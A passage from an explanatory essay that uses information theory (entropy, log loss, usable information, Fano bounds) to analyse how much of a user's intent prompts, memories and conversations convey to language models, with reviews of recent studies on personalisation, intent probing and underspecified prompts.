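Randomly assigning intents to volunteers and having them all send the same prompt from their own accounts can miss the leak we are looking for. A volunteer's saved memories reflect what that person usually wants, not the assigned intent, so the random assignment removes the relationship between S and G. Giving each account a history that matches its assigned intent avoids this problem.

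The test's result also depends on the choice of prompt. A test with "Summarise this report" might find no difference between two accounts that would produce different outputs for "same as last time". A system designer should therefore include prompts that refer to earlier work, the user's location or usual preferences.

The choice of what to compare also affects what a test can detect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalised and ordinary responses from nine models. On moral judgement questions, seven models used significantly more validating language when they had information about the user, but none showed a significant change in how it assigned blame. A test that compared only blame would have missed the effect of personalisation.

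*InferPriv* (2026) uses a related design to study privacy. An assistant drafts a message using facts from the user's memory, and a second model that sees only the draft gets up to three guesses about the user. If the draft asks for a low-sodium meal, the second model has to name the underlying attribute rather than repeat the request. If such guesses are more accurate when the assistant has the memory than when it doesn't, the output contains information from S. That information doesn't have to concern the intent, though. For example, an assistant that mentions the user's dog in every summary reveals information about the account without showing what kind of summary the user wants.

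#### Leaks that can spoil the test

Turning memory off may not remove all personal context. OpenAI says ChatGPT can still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. A temporary chat can use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting it. The list of sources below a response may be incomplete, so we can't use it as a record of the full input.

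The test can also change the accounts. Claude saves memories during a chat, so an early trial could affect later ones. Pausing its memory stops it from using existing memories or creating new ones, but a separate setting controls whether it can search past chats. Google warns that Gemini may continue to reflect emails or other data for days after they are deleted.

Two accounts may differ in their plans, features or locations as well as their history. Running both from the same network at the same time helps. Switching between them in random order also helps, because companies can update a system prompt in the middle of a test. Gemini has an option to regenerate a response without personalisation, which makes comparison convenient. But the model can still use earlier parts of the same chat after the user turns personalisation off, so each comparison should start in a new chat.

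A test through a stateless API avoids most of these problems because the developer controls the full input. But the result applies to the model, not to an app that adds personal data before calling it.

### Conversations

Many requests take several messages, so we have to count every user message and the model's earlier replies as input. Let Pᵢ be the user's i-th message, Oᵢ the reply to it, and Tᵢ₋₁ the transcript of all earlier messages and replies. Assume that the intent stays the same throughout, unlike intents that form during use, and that there is no other side information.

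The chain rule adds up what each message and each reply contributes in turn. A reply depends only on the transcript and the latest message, so it adds no information about the intent for someone who already has both. Only the user's messages contribute:

I(G;Oₙ) ≤ I(G;P₁) + I(G;P₂|T₁) + … + I(G;Pₙ|Tₙ₋₁).

Suppose the first prompt states the length and the reader, and the next message is "make it plainer, and leave out the figures". Each message gives 2 of the 4 bits, so the final summary can reflect all four choices. If we compared the summary with the first prompt alone, the model would seem to have recovered 2 bits that the prompt didn't contain.

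The model's earlier replies have to stay in the transcript even though they add no information about the intent on their own. If the model outputs "Formal or plain?" or "Plain or formal?" at random, and the user answers "the first one", neither the question nor the user's messages alone give any information about the tone. Together they give 1 bit, as the record and the prompt do in the "same as last time" example.

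Actions can count as messages too. If the model writes a formal summary and the user clicks the button for a new version, that makes it more likely that the user wanted a plain one. If we record only the typed text, the next summary may seem to contain information that the user never gave.

If the model has side information S from the start, S adds I(G;S) to the total, and we then calculate what each message adds given S and the transcript so far. We treat anything the model retrieves later, such as a past chat or an email, the same way from the point where it enters the conversation.

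## Why a better model recovers more from the same prompt

Two models given the same prompt can differ greatly in how often they produce what the user wanted. The data processing inequality allows this because it sets the same limit for both models but doesn't imply that either reaches it. Only the best possible guesser is sure to reach the limit.

### Splitting a model's loss in two

Suppose a model gives intent g the probability q(g|p) after reading prompt p. In the guessing game behind the definition of entropy, its penalty is −log₂ q(g|p) if g turns out to be the true intent. Machine learning researchers call this penalty the log loss. We can rewrite it as

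−log₂ q(g|p) = −log₂ Pr(g|p) + log₂ [Pr(g|p) / q(g|p)].

Averaged over all pairs of intents and prompts, the first term on the right is H(G|P). So

expected log loss = H(G|P) + D,

where D is the average of the second term. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, averaged over prompts. Since it is never negative, no model can get its expected loss below H(G|P), but a better model can have a smaller D.

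Suppose a prompt could be asking for either a lay summary or an expert one, and 90% of the users who send it want the lay summary. The remaining uncertainty about intent is 0.469 bits. A model that treats the two as equally likely has a log loss of 1 bit every time. Better knowledge of users can remove 0.531 bits of that loss on average. Only new information about this user, such as their answer to a question, can remove the other 0.469 bits.

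| Model's probability for the lay summary | Expected loss | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.795 bits | 0.326 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.998 bits | 0.529 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 10% | 3.005 bits | 2.536 bits |

Overconfidence can do as much harm as ignorance. The model that is 99.9% sure does almost no better than the one that gives even odds. The last row could describe a model that was trained on specialists' requests and now serves a school, where its assumptions about users are so wrong that it would do better with none.

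A smaller loss doesn't always change what the user gets. If the models in the first three rows picked the most likely intent, they would all write a lay summary and be right 90% of the time. The probabilities matter more when a model also has to decide whether to check with the user.

A model can also be wrong about how people write. In the earlier example, a user who doesn't mention figures still wants them one time in three. A very literal model that puts that probability at 1% has an average log loss of 2.22 bits on such prompts, compared with 0.92 for the best possible guesser.

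If a prompt states the length and the reader but leaves four equally likely intents, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits, and no model can do better. By contrast, a model can do badly even when the prompt settles the intent completely. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) points out that an inaccurate program for reading a target from a compressed representation can have a high loss even when the representation fully determines the target.

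The total loss doesn't show how large each part is. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) uses the same split for next-word prediction, and notes that we can't tell from a model's loss on a word how much comes from the unpredictability of language. A loss of 1 bit about an intent could come from a perfect model facing two equally likely intents, or from a poor model that treats odds of nine to one as even. A trained model's loss is therefore only an upper limit on H(G|P).

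### Comparing models with an ideal guesser

With simulated users, researchers can calculate the true probabilities and see how far a model falls short of them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) did this with flight recommendations. Each simulated user had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. An ideal assistant used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for every possible set of preferences. The past choices take the place of a prompt, since they are the assistant's only evidence of the user's preferences.

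The main comparison gave three versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, the same information about each user. The original version agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation about one time in three, the rate expected by chance. A version trained on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time.

Training on the true answers worked less well, likely because a user's choice can depend on preferences that earlier rounds haven't revealed, so the model has to learn from outcomes it couldn't have predicted. The ideal assistant's recommendations depend only on the evidence available at the time. For the same reason, the ideal assistant sometimes recommends the wrong flight, and a model that agrees with it can be wrong too.

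The errors also differed. When the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations disagreed with that assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the version trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%. Real users are less consistent than these simulated ones, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary requests.

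### Usable information

Even a model with accurate information about its users may fail to work out what a prompt implies. Suppose a user explains that meetings alternate between the board and the engineers, that the last one was for the board, and that the summary is for the meeting after next. The next meeting is for the engineers, so the summary is for the board. The prompt determines the intended reader, but a weak model might do no better than chance at identifying it. If the model first lists the meetings in order, it can find the answer. The list contains no more Shannon information about the intended reader than the prompt does, but the model can use more of that information.

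Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of rules the reader is able to use. Each rule turns a prompt, or the absence of one, into probabilities over intents. In our notation:

- H_V(G|P) is the lowest expected log loss of any rule in V when the reader has the prompt.
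- H_V(G) is the lowest expected log loss of any rule in V when the reader has no prompt.
- I_V(P → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G|P) is the usable information.

The reader must also be able to ignore the prompt. If it can give certain probabilities after reading one prompt, it must be able to give them whatever the prompt is. This guarantees that usable information is never negative on average. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

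Usable information can be negative for a single request. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), this means the model would have done better to ignore the input. In the earlier example, one user in ten types the wrong word. When someone who wants a lay summary types "expert", the reader's probability for the true intent falls from 50% to 10%, which is −2.3 bits of usable information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with RSA, which encrypts messages with a public key and decrypts them with a private key. The public key determines the private one, but computing the private key from it is impractical if the key is large. For someone who knows the public key, an encrypted request therefore carries the same Shannon information about the intent as the plain version. But a reader limited to ordinary language processing gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version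 and much more from the plain one. Processing, such as decryption, can therefore increase usable information.

There is still a limit to the increase. Let t(P) be the result of any processing of the prompt alone. No rule can have an expected loss below the true conditional entropy, so

H_V(G|t(P)) ≥ H(G|t(P)) ≥ H(G|P),

where the second step is the data processing inequality. If the reader can also give the correct overall probabilities of intents when it has no prompt, then H_V(G) = H(G), and subtracting gives

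I_V(t(P) → G) ≤ I(G;P).

Processing can thus raise usable information to the Shannon limit but not above it. In the meeting example, writing out the order raises it from 0 bits to 1 bit, which is all the information the prompt contains about the reader. Without the condition on the overall probabilities, part of the reduction in loss may only make up for a poor starting guess.

According to *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, such gains make existing information more usable and do not violate the inequality. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) similarly argue in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that the conclusion that processing brings no benefit holds only for the optimal classifier, which corresponds to the best possible guesser.

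A capable reader also lets the sender say less. *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon's information theory* (Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who wants a receiver to be able to prove certain statements. The sender can leave out anything the receiver can deduce. The minimum number of bits is the same even if the sender doesn't know what the receiver already knows, though the two may need to exchange several messages. Likewise, someone who asks for a summary for eight-year-olds doesn't need to add that it should avoid jargon, if the model can infer that.

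### Readers who are still learning about users

Usable information assumes that the reader has found the best rule available to it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) consider a reader that starts with some beliefs and updates them from a limited number of examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is how much seeing the prompt reduces the reader's expected log loss, given the reader's beliefs at that point.

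This quantity can be negative even on average. In a version of one of their examples, half of users want a formal tone and half want a plain one. Half of all prompts mention that the report arrived on Tuesday, regardless of the tone wanted. A reader that treats the two as related gives the formal tone a probability of two thirds if the prompt mentions Tuesday and one third if it doesn't. Its expected loss rises from 1 bit without the prompt to about 1.085 bits with it, so the prompt provides about −0.085 bits.

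With enough examples, the Bayesian quantity approaches I(G;P), provided the true distribution is among those the reader considers possible and some technical conditions hold. If it isn't among them, the quantity approaches the usable information for the distributions the reader considers. For a reader of the first kind, Pimentel and Cotterell also interpret the excess loss D as information that further data would give about the distribution itself. In the example with odds of nine to one, D is 0.531 bits, which better knowledge of users could remove.

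The data processing inequality doesn't hold for Bayesian mutual information. For example, users who type more exclamation marks than average might tend to want an informal summary. A reader who doesn't know the average can't tell whether three is a lot, but can use the count immediately if someone replaces it with its difference from the average. Pimentel and Cotterell's version has a Poisson-distributed count with an unknown mean, and a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends on how far the count is from that mean. The difference contains no more Shannon information than the count, but it lowers the reader's loss.

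Their experiments show a similar effect with language. They trained small classifiers to label parts of speech and grammatical relations from the internal representations of BERT and similar language models. These representations contain the same Shannon information about the labels as the original sentences. But when training examples for English grammatical relations were scarce, the classifiers overfitted and predicted worse with the representations than without them. With plenty of English data, the representations from ALBERT, a variant of BERT, were the most informative.

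### Readers with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, focus on computing time. Among all programs that predict the data and run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

program length + expected log loss.

The expected log loss of this program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to a reader with that much time. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure such a reader can find.

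A computation can increase time-bounded entropy even if it adds no randomness. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The string has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines it. But to any reader limited to a practical amount of computation, it looks like nearly n bits of pure chance. (This relies on the widely held but unproved assumption that such generators exist.)

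Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict cellular automata. These are rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. The models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under any such rule, the starting row determines the final one, so the Shannon uncertainty about the final row given the starting row is zero. The models learned rule 15 quickly, improved gradually on rule 54 with more training compute, and made no progress on rule 30.

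Few prompts are this hard to work through. But a long contract or a large program attached to a request might determine what the user needs in a way that is hard to work out, and a model with more time could recover more of it. Finzi and colleagues apply the exact definitions to whole datasets, which suit them better than single requests do, because any useful program would be far longer than the few bits of one intent.

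### Whether the processing brings in outside knowledge

In a blog post replying to Xu and colleagues and to Pimentel and Cotterell, Lydia Nottingham accepts their facts but thinks they miss the point. Nottingham argues that "information sneaks into the equation through selecting which processing function to use". In the Poisson example, whoever subtracts the mean has to know it, and the reader doesn't. Learned representations like BERT's come from far more text than the sentences people later apply them to. Even someone who tries every key to a cipher has to know something about the language to recognise the right result. Nottingham reports having no training in the field and describes the conclusion as very uncertain.

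The objection is convincing for the Poisson example. A reader who learned the mean could subtract it without help, and the processed number would then have no advantage over the original count. The objection also applies to many gains from better models. A model that knows what most users mean by "brief" has learned this from other people's text, which a comparison that counts only the current prompt leaves out.

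Outside knowledge is a less convincing explanation for RSA with a known public key. Finding the private key takes only computation, and the right key can be identified without any knowledge of the language. The reader does need to know a decryption method, but the method is the same for every message and contains no information about what a particular sender wants. Similarly, someone who knows the rule of a cellular automaton and has enough time can work out the final row without outside data. Outside knowledge therefore explains some of the gains from processing, and computing time explains others.

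The two sides disagree about which quantity describes an actual reader, though both accept Shannon's theorem. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, "invalidating the famous data processing inequality", but their examples show only that usable information, a different quantity from Shannon's, doesn't obey it. H(G|P) is the right quantity for a claim that no model could identify the intent from the prompt. To predict how well a particular model will do, we need its expected loss or the information usable to it. Anyone who uses the Shannon limit to forecast a model's performance assumes that D is zero.

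### Intents that a model represents but doesn't act on

A model can also work out the intent and then fail to use it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested this with messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. In half of the messages, an opening sentence shows that the sender wants recognition, for example by saying they are proud of the object, and in the other half, the sender asks for blunt criticism. The rest of the message is identical. The test used 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent.

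Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the intent from the model's hidden state just before the reply, and tested it only on wordings it hadn't seen in training. At its best layer, the probe was right essentially every time in all six models, which had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

The models' replies reflected the intent much less reliably. When the sender wanted recognition, three of the models avoided giving unwanted feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three avoided it 82% to 93% of the time. The replies were scored automatically using a word list, and the scores matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of a sample of 60.

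Llama-3.1-8B offered feedback in 43% of its replies to messages that sought recognition and 68% of its replies to messages that asked for criticism. If the two intents are equally common, knowing whether a reply offers feedback provides only about 0.05 bits of information about the intent, while the prompt and the hidden state each provide about 1 bit. Other features of the replies may reveal more, but much of the information available to the model clearly didn't affect whether it offered feedback.

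Nikolaou and colleagues showed that hidden states preserve the prompt. The probe shows that even a simple linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, can extract nearly the full bit of usable information about the intent from the state, while the rest of the model uses much less of it.

Kwon raised the share of appropriate replies to people seeking recognition from 65% to 98% without changing the prompt, by adding a suitable vector to the hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B during generation. An explicit instruction about the intent raised the share to 93%, whereas a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. The explicit instruction helped even though the original message already made the intent clear. So when a more explicit prompt gives a better result, we can't conclude that the first prompt lacked information. The same effect might partly explain why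 Peng found that structured prompts helped weaker models more.

In two of the models, the vector also cut the feedback that people had asked for from about 80% of replies to about 10%, so it is more useful as a demonstration than as a remedy.

The evidence that models infer unstated intents is somewhat weaker. In another test, the sender said only that the object was a birthday present, which suggested they wanted appreciation, or that it was going in a portfolio, which suggested they wanted scrutiny. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, but counting words alone was right 65% of the time. Kwon also chose which intent each context implied, so H(G|P) was zero by design. Outside the test, a person might want criticism of a birthday present while there is still time to fix it.

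Most of the messages came from templates, though Kwon wrote 23 by hand, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. That model also represented the intent almost perfectly, and it replied appropriately 78% of the time. Leading models may behave differently, and outside researchers usually can't inspect their hidden states.

There was a similar gap in the flight experiment, where the right probabilities are known. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the user's preferences, then fed these beliefs into the ideal assistant's decision rule. The model trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Its recommendations improved when it was given the beliefs of the model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, but they were still worse than that model's. It was therefore worse than that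 model at both forming beliefs and acting on them.

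## Measuring how much intent a prompt leaves open

We could calculate H(G|P) in the summary example because we had made up the probabilities. Nobody knows the probabilities for real users, and counting prompts doesn't reveal them because almost every prompt is unique. If 400 prompts each occur once, every prompt appears to determine its intent, and the estimate of H(G|P) is 0 bits even if the users typed at random. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, proves that the most common estimation methods can give arbitrarily poor results when researchers misapply them. Testing how well someone can predict intents from prompts they haven't seen before is safer.

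### The procedure

1. List the possible intents, and ask each participant to mark theirs before writing anything. People who answer after reading an output may report a preference that the output gave them.
2. Ask each participant to write the prompt they would normally send.
3. Show each prompt to a guesser, who assigns a probability to every intent on the list. The guesser can be a person, a language model or a trained classifier, but it must not have learned from these particular prompts.
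4. Average the log loss, −log₂ q(g|p), where q(g|p) is the probability the guesser gave to the intent that the participant had marked.

We can recruit people who already have a report to summarise. Their wishes are real, but we have to estimate H(G) from their answers. Alternatively, we can assign each participant one of the 16 intents at random, which fixes H(G) at 4 bits. These participants may copy the wording of their instructions or mention details they would normally leave out. Showing them an example of the summary they are supposed to want, instead of describing it, reduces the copying.

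Filling in the form first can influence the prompts, since someone who has just ticked a box for tone is more likely to mention tone. To check for this, a second group can write their prompts first and then fill in the form before seeing any output. If the first group mentions tone much more often, the form has made their prompts more informative than they would otherwise be.

A guesser that gives the true intent zero probability has infinite loss. We can prevent this by mixing its probabilities with a uniform guess, giving the uniform guess 1% of the weight. With 16 intents, this adds at most 0.015 bits to any loss and caps the loss on a single prompt at about 10.6 bits.

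### What the loss proves

Suppose we assign intents to 400 participants and the average loss is 2.6 bits. The expected loss is H(G|P) plus a penalty for the guesser's own errors, so H(G|P) is at most about 2.6 bits, and the prompts convey at least 1.4 of the 4 bits. If the losses on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 2 bits, chance could shift these figures by about 0.2 bits either way.

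The loss doesn't establish that the prompts give at most 1.4 bits, because a better guesser might do much better with the same prompts. So 2.6 bits is only an upper bound on the uncertainty the prompts leave, and Fano's inequality needs a lower bound. Using 2.6 bits anyway would give a minimum error of about 41%, when the true minimum could be zero. The measurement does prove that the best possible guesser is right at least 2^(−2.6), or about 16%, of the time.

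*Don't Say It!* (2026) shows how much the choice of guesser can matter in the word game Taboo, where players describe a target word without using forbidden words. When models wrote the descriptions, people named the target 31% of the time. The small model Gemma 3 4B needed between five and ten guesses to match a person's accuracy with one, and gpt-oss-20b was right at most 2.5% of the time even with ten. A researcher using only gpt-oss-20b as the guesser might have concluded that the descriptions revealed almost nothing.

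When intents are very detailed, H(G) may be too large to establish from a small sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. For example, if 400 users all report different intents, their answers can't establish that H(G) is much above 17 bits, because that result would be quite likely even with only 160,000 equally likely intents, which have an entropy of about 17 bits. The limit hardly matters for a list of 16 intents, and it doesn't apply if we assign the intents ourselves, because we then know H(G).

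To prove a lower bound on how much intent prompts leave open, we need to know the joint distribution of intents and prompts or assume something about it. We could assume, for example, that a prompt gives information only through the choices it states. Each of the four choices can be stated either way or not at all, so there are 81 types of prompt. With enough participants, we could estimate H(G|P) by counting the intents behind each type. The estimate would be too high if spelling or vocabulary also gave information about the intended reader.

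### Ceilings on recovering a speaker's meaning

Cheng and Cotterell calculate such limits for human language, with meanings in place of intents and utterances in place of prompts. They split H(G|P) into the ambiguity that the context, S, resolves and the ambiguity that remains.

Theorem 1 rearranges Fano's inequality to give an upper bound on the probability of recovering the right meaning from the utterance alone. That probability appears on both sides of the inequality, so the bound is computed numerically as the largest value that satisfies it.

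Theorem 2 covers continuous meanings such as colours, where a guess counts as right if it is within a distance ε of the truth. Cheng and Cotterell place as many points as possible in the space of meanings, all at least 2ε apart, and divide the space into cells by assigning each meaning to its nearest point. They then apply Fano's inequality to guessing the right cell.

The proof assumes that a guess within ε of the true meaning always identifies the right cell, which can fail near a border between cells. Suppose meanings lie on a line from 0 to 0.4 and ε is 0.1, so the points are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. If the meaning is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.11 and the utterance gives no information, the theorem caps the chance of a guess within ε at about 77%, but a guess of 0.1 is always within ε. Treating each guess as a short list of neighbouring cells would fix the proof but raise the cap.

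#### Artificial languages

Cheng and Cotterell tested both theorems on languages whose joint distribution they had designed. The discrete version has ten equally likely meanings, ten contexts and 15 symbols. Ten symbols each name one meaning. The other five, like the phrase "same as last time", reveal nothing by themselves but determine the meaning for someone who knows the context. Small neural networks trained to predict the meaning from the symbol alone stayed below the ceiling in all six languages.

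Theorem 1 follows from Fano's inequality, so it doesn't need experimental support, but its ceiling can be well above what any guesser can achieve. If speakers name the meaning 40% of the time, H(G|P) is about 1.99 bits and the ceiling is 66%, while the best possible guesser is right only 46% of the time. That guesser is right whenever the symbol names the meaning and one time in ten otherwise.

The networks also stayed below the ceiling for continuous meanings. But Cheng and Cotterell drew those meanings from small discs around the chosen points, well away from the borders, so this test was unlikely to reveal the problem with Theorem 2.

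#### Dropped pronouns in Mandarin

Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear. Cheng and Cotterell started with about 2.15 million television subtitles and kept the 904,996 that had exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped. Speakers dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of these. The task was to identify the pronoun from 12 possibilities, and the calculated ceiling was 0.93 or 0.94 (the paper gives both figures).

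A simple baseline copies the pronoun if the sentence contains one and otherwise guesses "I". It is right 85% of the time overall, but for only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of six open models barely beat it. Three of these models were also trained on images, which made little difference. These results make sense if the missing information is in the scene on screen, which the models never saw.

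Cheng and Cotterell take the result as a sign that the sentence alone carries little information about a dropped pronoun. They may be right, but neither poor guesses nor their ceiling can prove it. They appear to have calculated the ceiling from only 13 forms, the 12 pronouns and "dropped", whereas the models read the whole sentence. The other words can help identify the pronoun, as in a question about whether someone has chewing gum, which probably leaves out "you". H(G|P) for whole sentences may therefore be lower than their estimate, and the true ceiling higher than 0.94.

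#### Colour descriptions

The third test uses a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured chips so that a listener can pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly and trained models to estimate the chip's colour from the description alone. Each colour was a point in a three-dimensional space, with each coordinate scaled from 0 to 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, the calculated ceiling was 0.70, and no model exceeded it.

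People can describe a colour in too many ways to estimate H(G|P) by counting. Cheng and Cotterell therefore trained a classifier to predict the cell from the description and used its average log loss as H(G|P), where G is now the cell. This loss is an upper estimate of H(G|P), but a ceiling requires a lower estimate, because a better classifier would have reduced the loss and raised the ceiling. They also averaged the loss over training and test data together, which probably made it too small and the ceiling too high. It isn't clear which error is larger, so 0.70 is a reasonable estimate but not a proven limit, even apart from the gap in Theorem 2.

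#### The role of context

Cheng and Cotterell assume that listeners who know the context understand the speaker completely, so H(G|P,S) is zero. They designed the artificial languages this way and assumed it for Mandarin speakers. In the colour game, they made it true by discarding rounds where the listener chose wrongly, which also removed the evidence of how often people misunderstand each other.

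The ceilings don't depend on this assumption, because they use only the total, H(G|P). But the assumption matters when we choose how to reduce the shortfall. If viewers often can't tell whom a line refers to, giving a model the video will help less than the assumption implies. Similarly, even a colleague who knows the user and has read the report might not know from the prompt whether the user wants figures.

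None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think it plausible that leading models would come closer to the ceilings. The experiments therefore show little about how much of a speaker's meaning the best current models can recover.

### What a transcript loses

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used log loss to compare how much recorded sentences and their transcripts reveal about whether the speaker is sarcastic, which of ten emotions they express, and whether the sentence is a question. Prosody is the melody of speech, including its pitch, tempo and loudness. They trained versions of the speech model Whisper on the audio and of the language model GPT-2 on the text, then subtracted each model's log loss from the entropy of the feature being predicted.

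The audio gave about 0.22 bits of information about sarcasm, out of a possible 1 bit, and the transcript gave about 0.02 bits. The audio also gave more than ten times as much information as the transcript about emotion, a difference of 0.46 bits. The ratio was smaller for questions, where the audio gave about 0.65 bits and the transcript about 0.27, because word order often identifies a question even without the question mark.

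Both figures in each pair are lower estimates, so neither their ratio nor their difference is a bound. A better text model could narrow the gap, and Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use the most powerful ones available. They also chose their models' settings using the test data, which makes the losses slightly too low. For sarcasm, they had only 690 sentences, and each model received a single sentence without the preceding dialogue, which often makes sarcasm obvious.

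Still, nobody could tell from the words "I really love this place!" alone whether the speaker is sincere. If someone dictates a request and the model receives only a transcript, the data processing inequality applies to the transcription, and any hint in the speaker's tone is lost. This loss matters more for an angry complaint than for a summary.

The same caution applies to measuring side information, such as a user's saved memory. We could compare the guesser's losses with and without the memory, but the difference might reflect how well the guesser uses the memory as well as how much information the memory adds.

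### Why varied outputs don't measure uncertain intent

Sending the same prompt to a model many times and seeing how much the outputs vary measures H(O|P), the uncertainty about the output given the prompt. This avoids the effort of recording users' intents, but it doesn't measure H(G|P), the uncertainty about the intent given the prompt. Either quantity can be high when the other is low.

When a user asks for a poem and would be happy with any poem, the outputs may vary widely even though there is no doubt about what the user wants. Suppose instead that on a Monday, users ask an assistant to book a room for "next Friday". Half mean the Friday of that week and half mean the one after. A model that always books the earlier date produces no variation, although the prompt leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the intent. If a user adds that either Friday is fine, the uncertainty disappears, but the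 model might start to vary its choice.

We can still use repeated outputs to guess the user's intent. We sort 100 outputs by the intent each would satisfy, treat the shares as probabilities, and score them against the recorded intents. If we mix in a uniform guess with 1% weight, the model that always books the earlier Friday has an average loss of about 3.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for treating the dates as equally likely.

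Some measures have confusing names. *Intention Collapse* (2026) defines "intention entropy" as the entropy of a model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. This entropy is low whenever the model has a standard opening, and small changes at the end of the prompt can affect it. It measures uncertainty about the model's first token, not uncertainty about the user's intent.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* separates the variation in responses into three parts: differences between intents, differences between phrasings of the same intent, and differences between responses to the same prompt. To get natural paraphrases, Kunievsky and Evans translated prompts through several languages and back into English. Intent generally accounted for more of the variation in larger models, though the gains were uneven and often modest.

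This is a useful test of consistency, but it doesn't measure correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge. A model could get a perfect score even if it wrote formally whenever users asked for a plain tone, and plainly whenever they asked for a formal one. Detecting the reversal would require a record of what the users wanted.

#### Prompts and response uncertainty

Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, argue that more informative prompts make a model's responses less uncertain. In their account, the model first turns the prompt into a "prompt concept", Z, which is its understanding of the task. From this it derives a "response concept", R, and then puts R into words. If each stage depends only on the one before, then

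H(O|P) ≤ H(Z|P) + H(R|Z) + H(O|R).

They attribute the first term mainly to missing details in the prompt and the second to the quality of the model. The third term covers both tasks with no fixed answer, such as predicting a coin toss, and different wordings of the same answer.

The inequality is correct, but H(Z|P) measures uncertainty about what the model takes the task to be, while H(G|P) measures uncertainty about what the user intended. A model that always reads "next Friday" the same way has no uncertainty about Z, even if many users meant the other date.

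Zhang and colleagues also claim that H(O|P) strictly decreases as the prompt becomes more informative. Their proof treats H(O|P) as equal to the average uncertainty about the output once Z is known, which is wrong whenever the prompt leaves Z uncertain and the output depends on Z. The weaker claim that extra details don't increase the uncertainty on average does hold, provided the model's responses to a short prompt are the correctly weighted mixture of its responses to all the longer ones. A real model may not behave like this, as the example of the user who accepts either Friday shows.

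In their main experiment, they removed more and more of the text from 100 multiple-choice medical questions and sampled 100 answers to each version. As they removed more, the answers became less accurate and generally more varied. Gemma 2 27B was more accurate with the full text than GPT-4o mini was with 80% of it or less.

This is good evidence that missing facts make models less reliable. But everyone who asks one of these questions wants the correct answer, so the experiment measures information about the answer rather than about differences between users. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can be "blindly confident in incorrect answers".

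### What real prompts leave unstated

Several recent studies examine prompts that omit something important. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20. Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt didn't mention it. Yet in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

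Models reliably met unstated requirements about format in 70.7% of cases, but did so in only 22.9% of cases for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Relying on models to guess requirements is risky because their defaults change. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make its output easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

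These figures don't measure how much users' intents vary. Yang and colleagues took the requirements from existing prompts and a language model's suggestions, and kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important. If every traveller wants a weather warning, a prompt that doesn't mention one leaves no uncertainty about whether to include it, and a model that omits it has the wrong default. If only half of travellers want one, giving them all the same answer will leave some unsatisfied.

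Real requests to coding agents often contain little detail. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the first messages of 718 real sessions. In 88% of them, the user stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of tasks in two standard benchmarks. Rewriting 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests lowered the success rates of seven models by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

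Saying what the program should do instead raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and information about the user's system had no measurable benefit. The agents could also read the code, so they may have had details that the message left out. The amount of detail in a prompt, like its length, is a poor guide to I(G;P).

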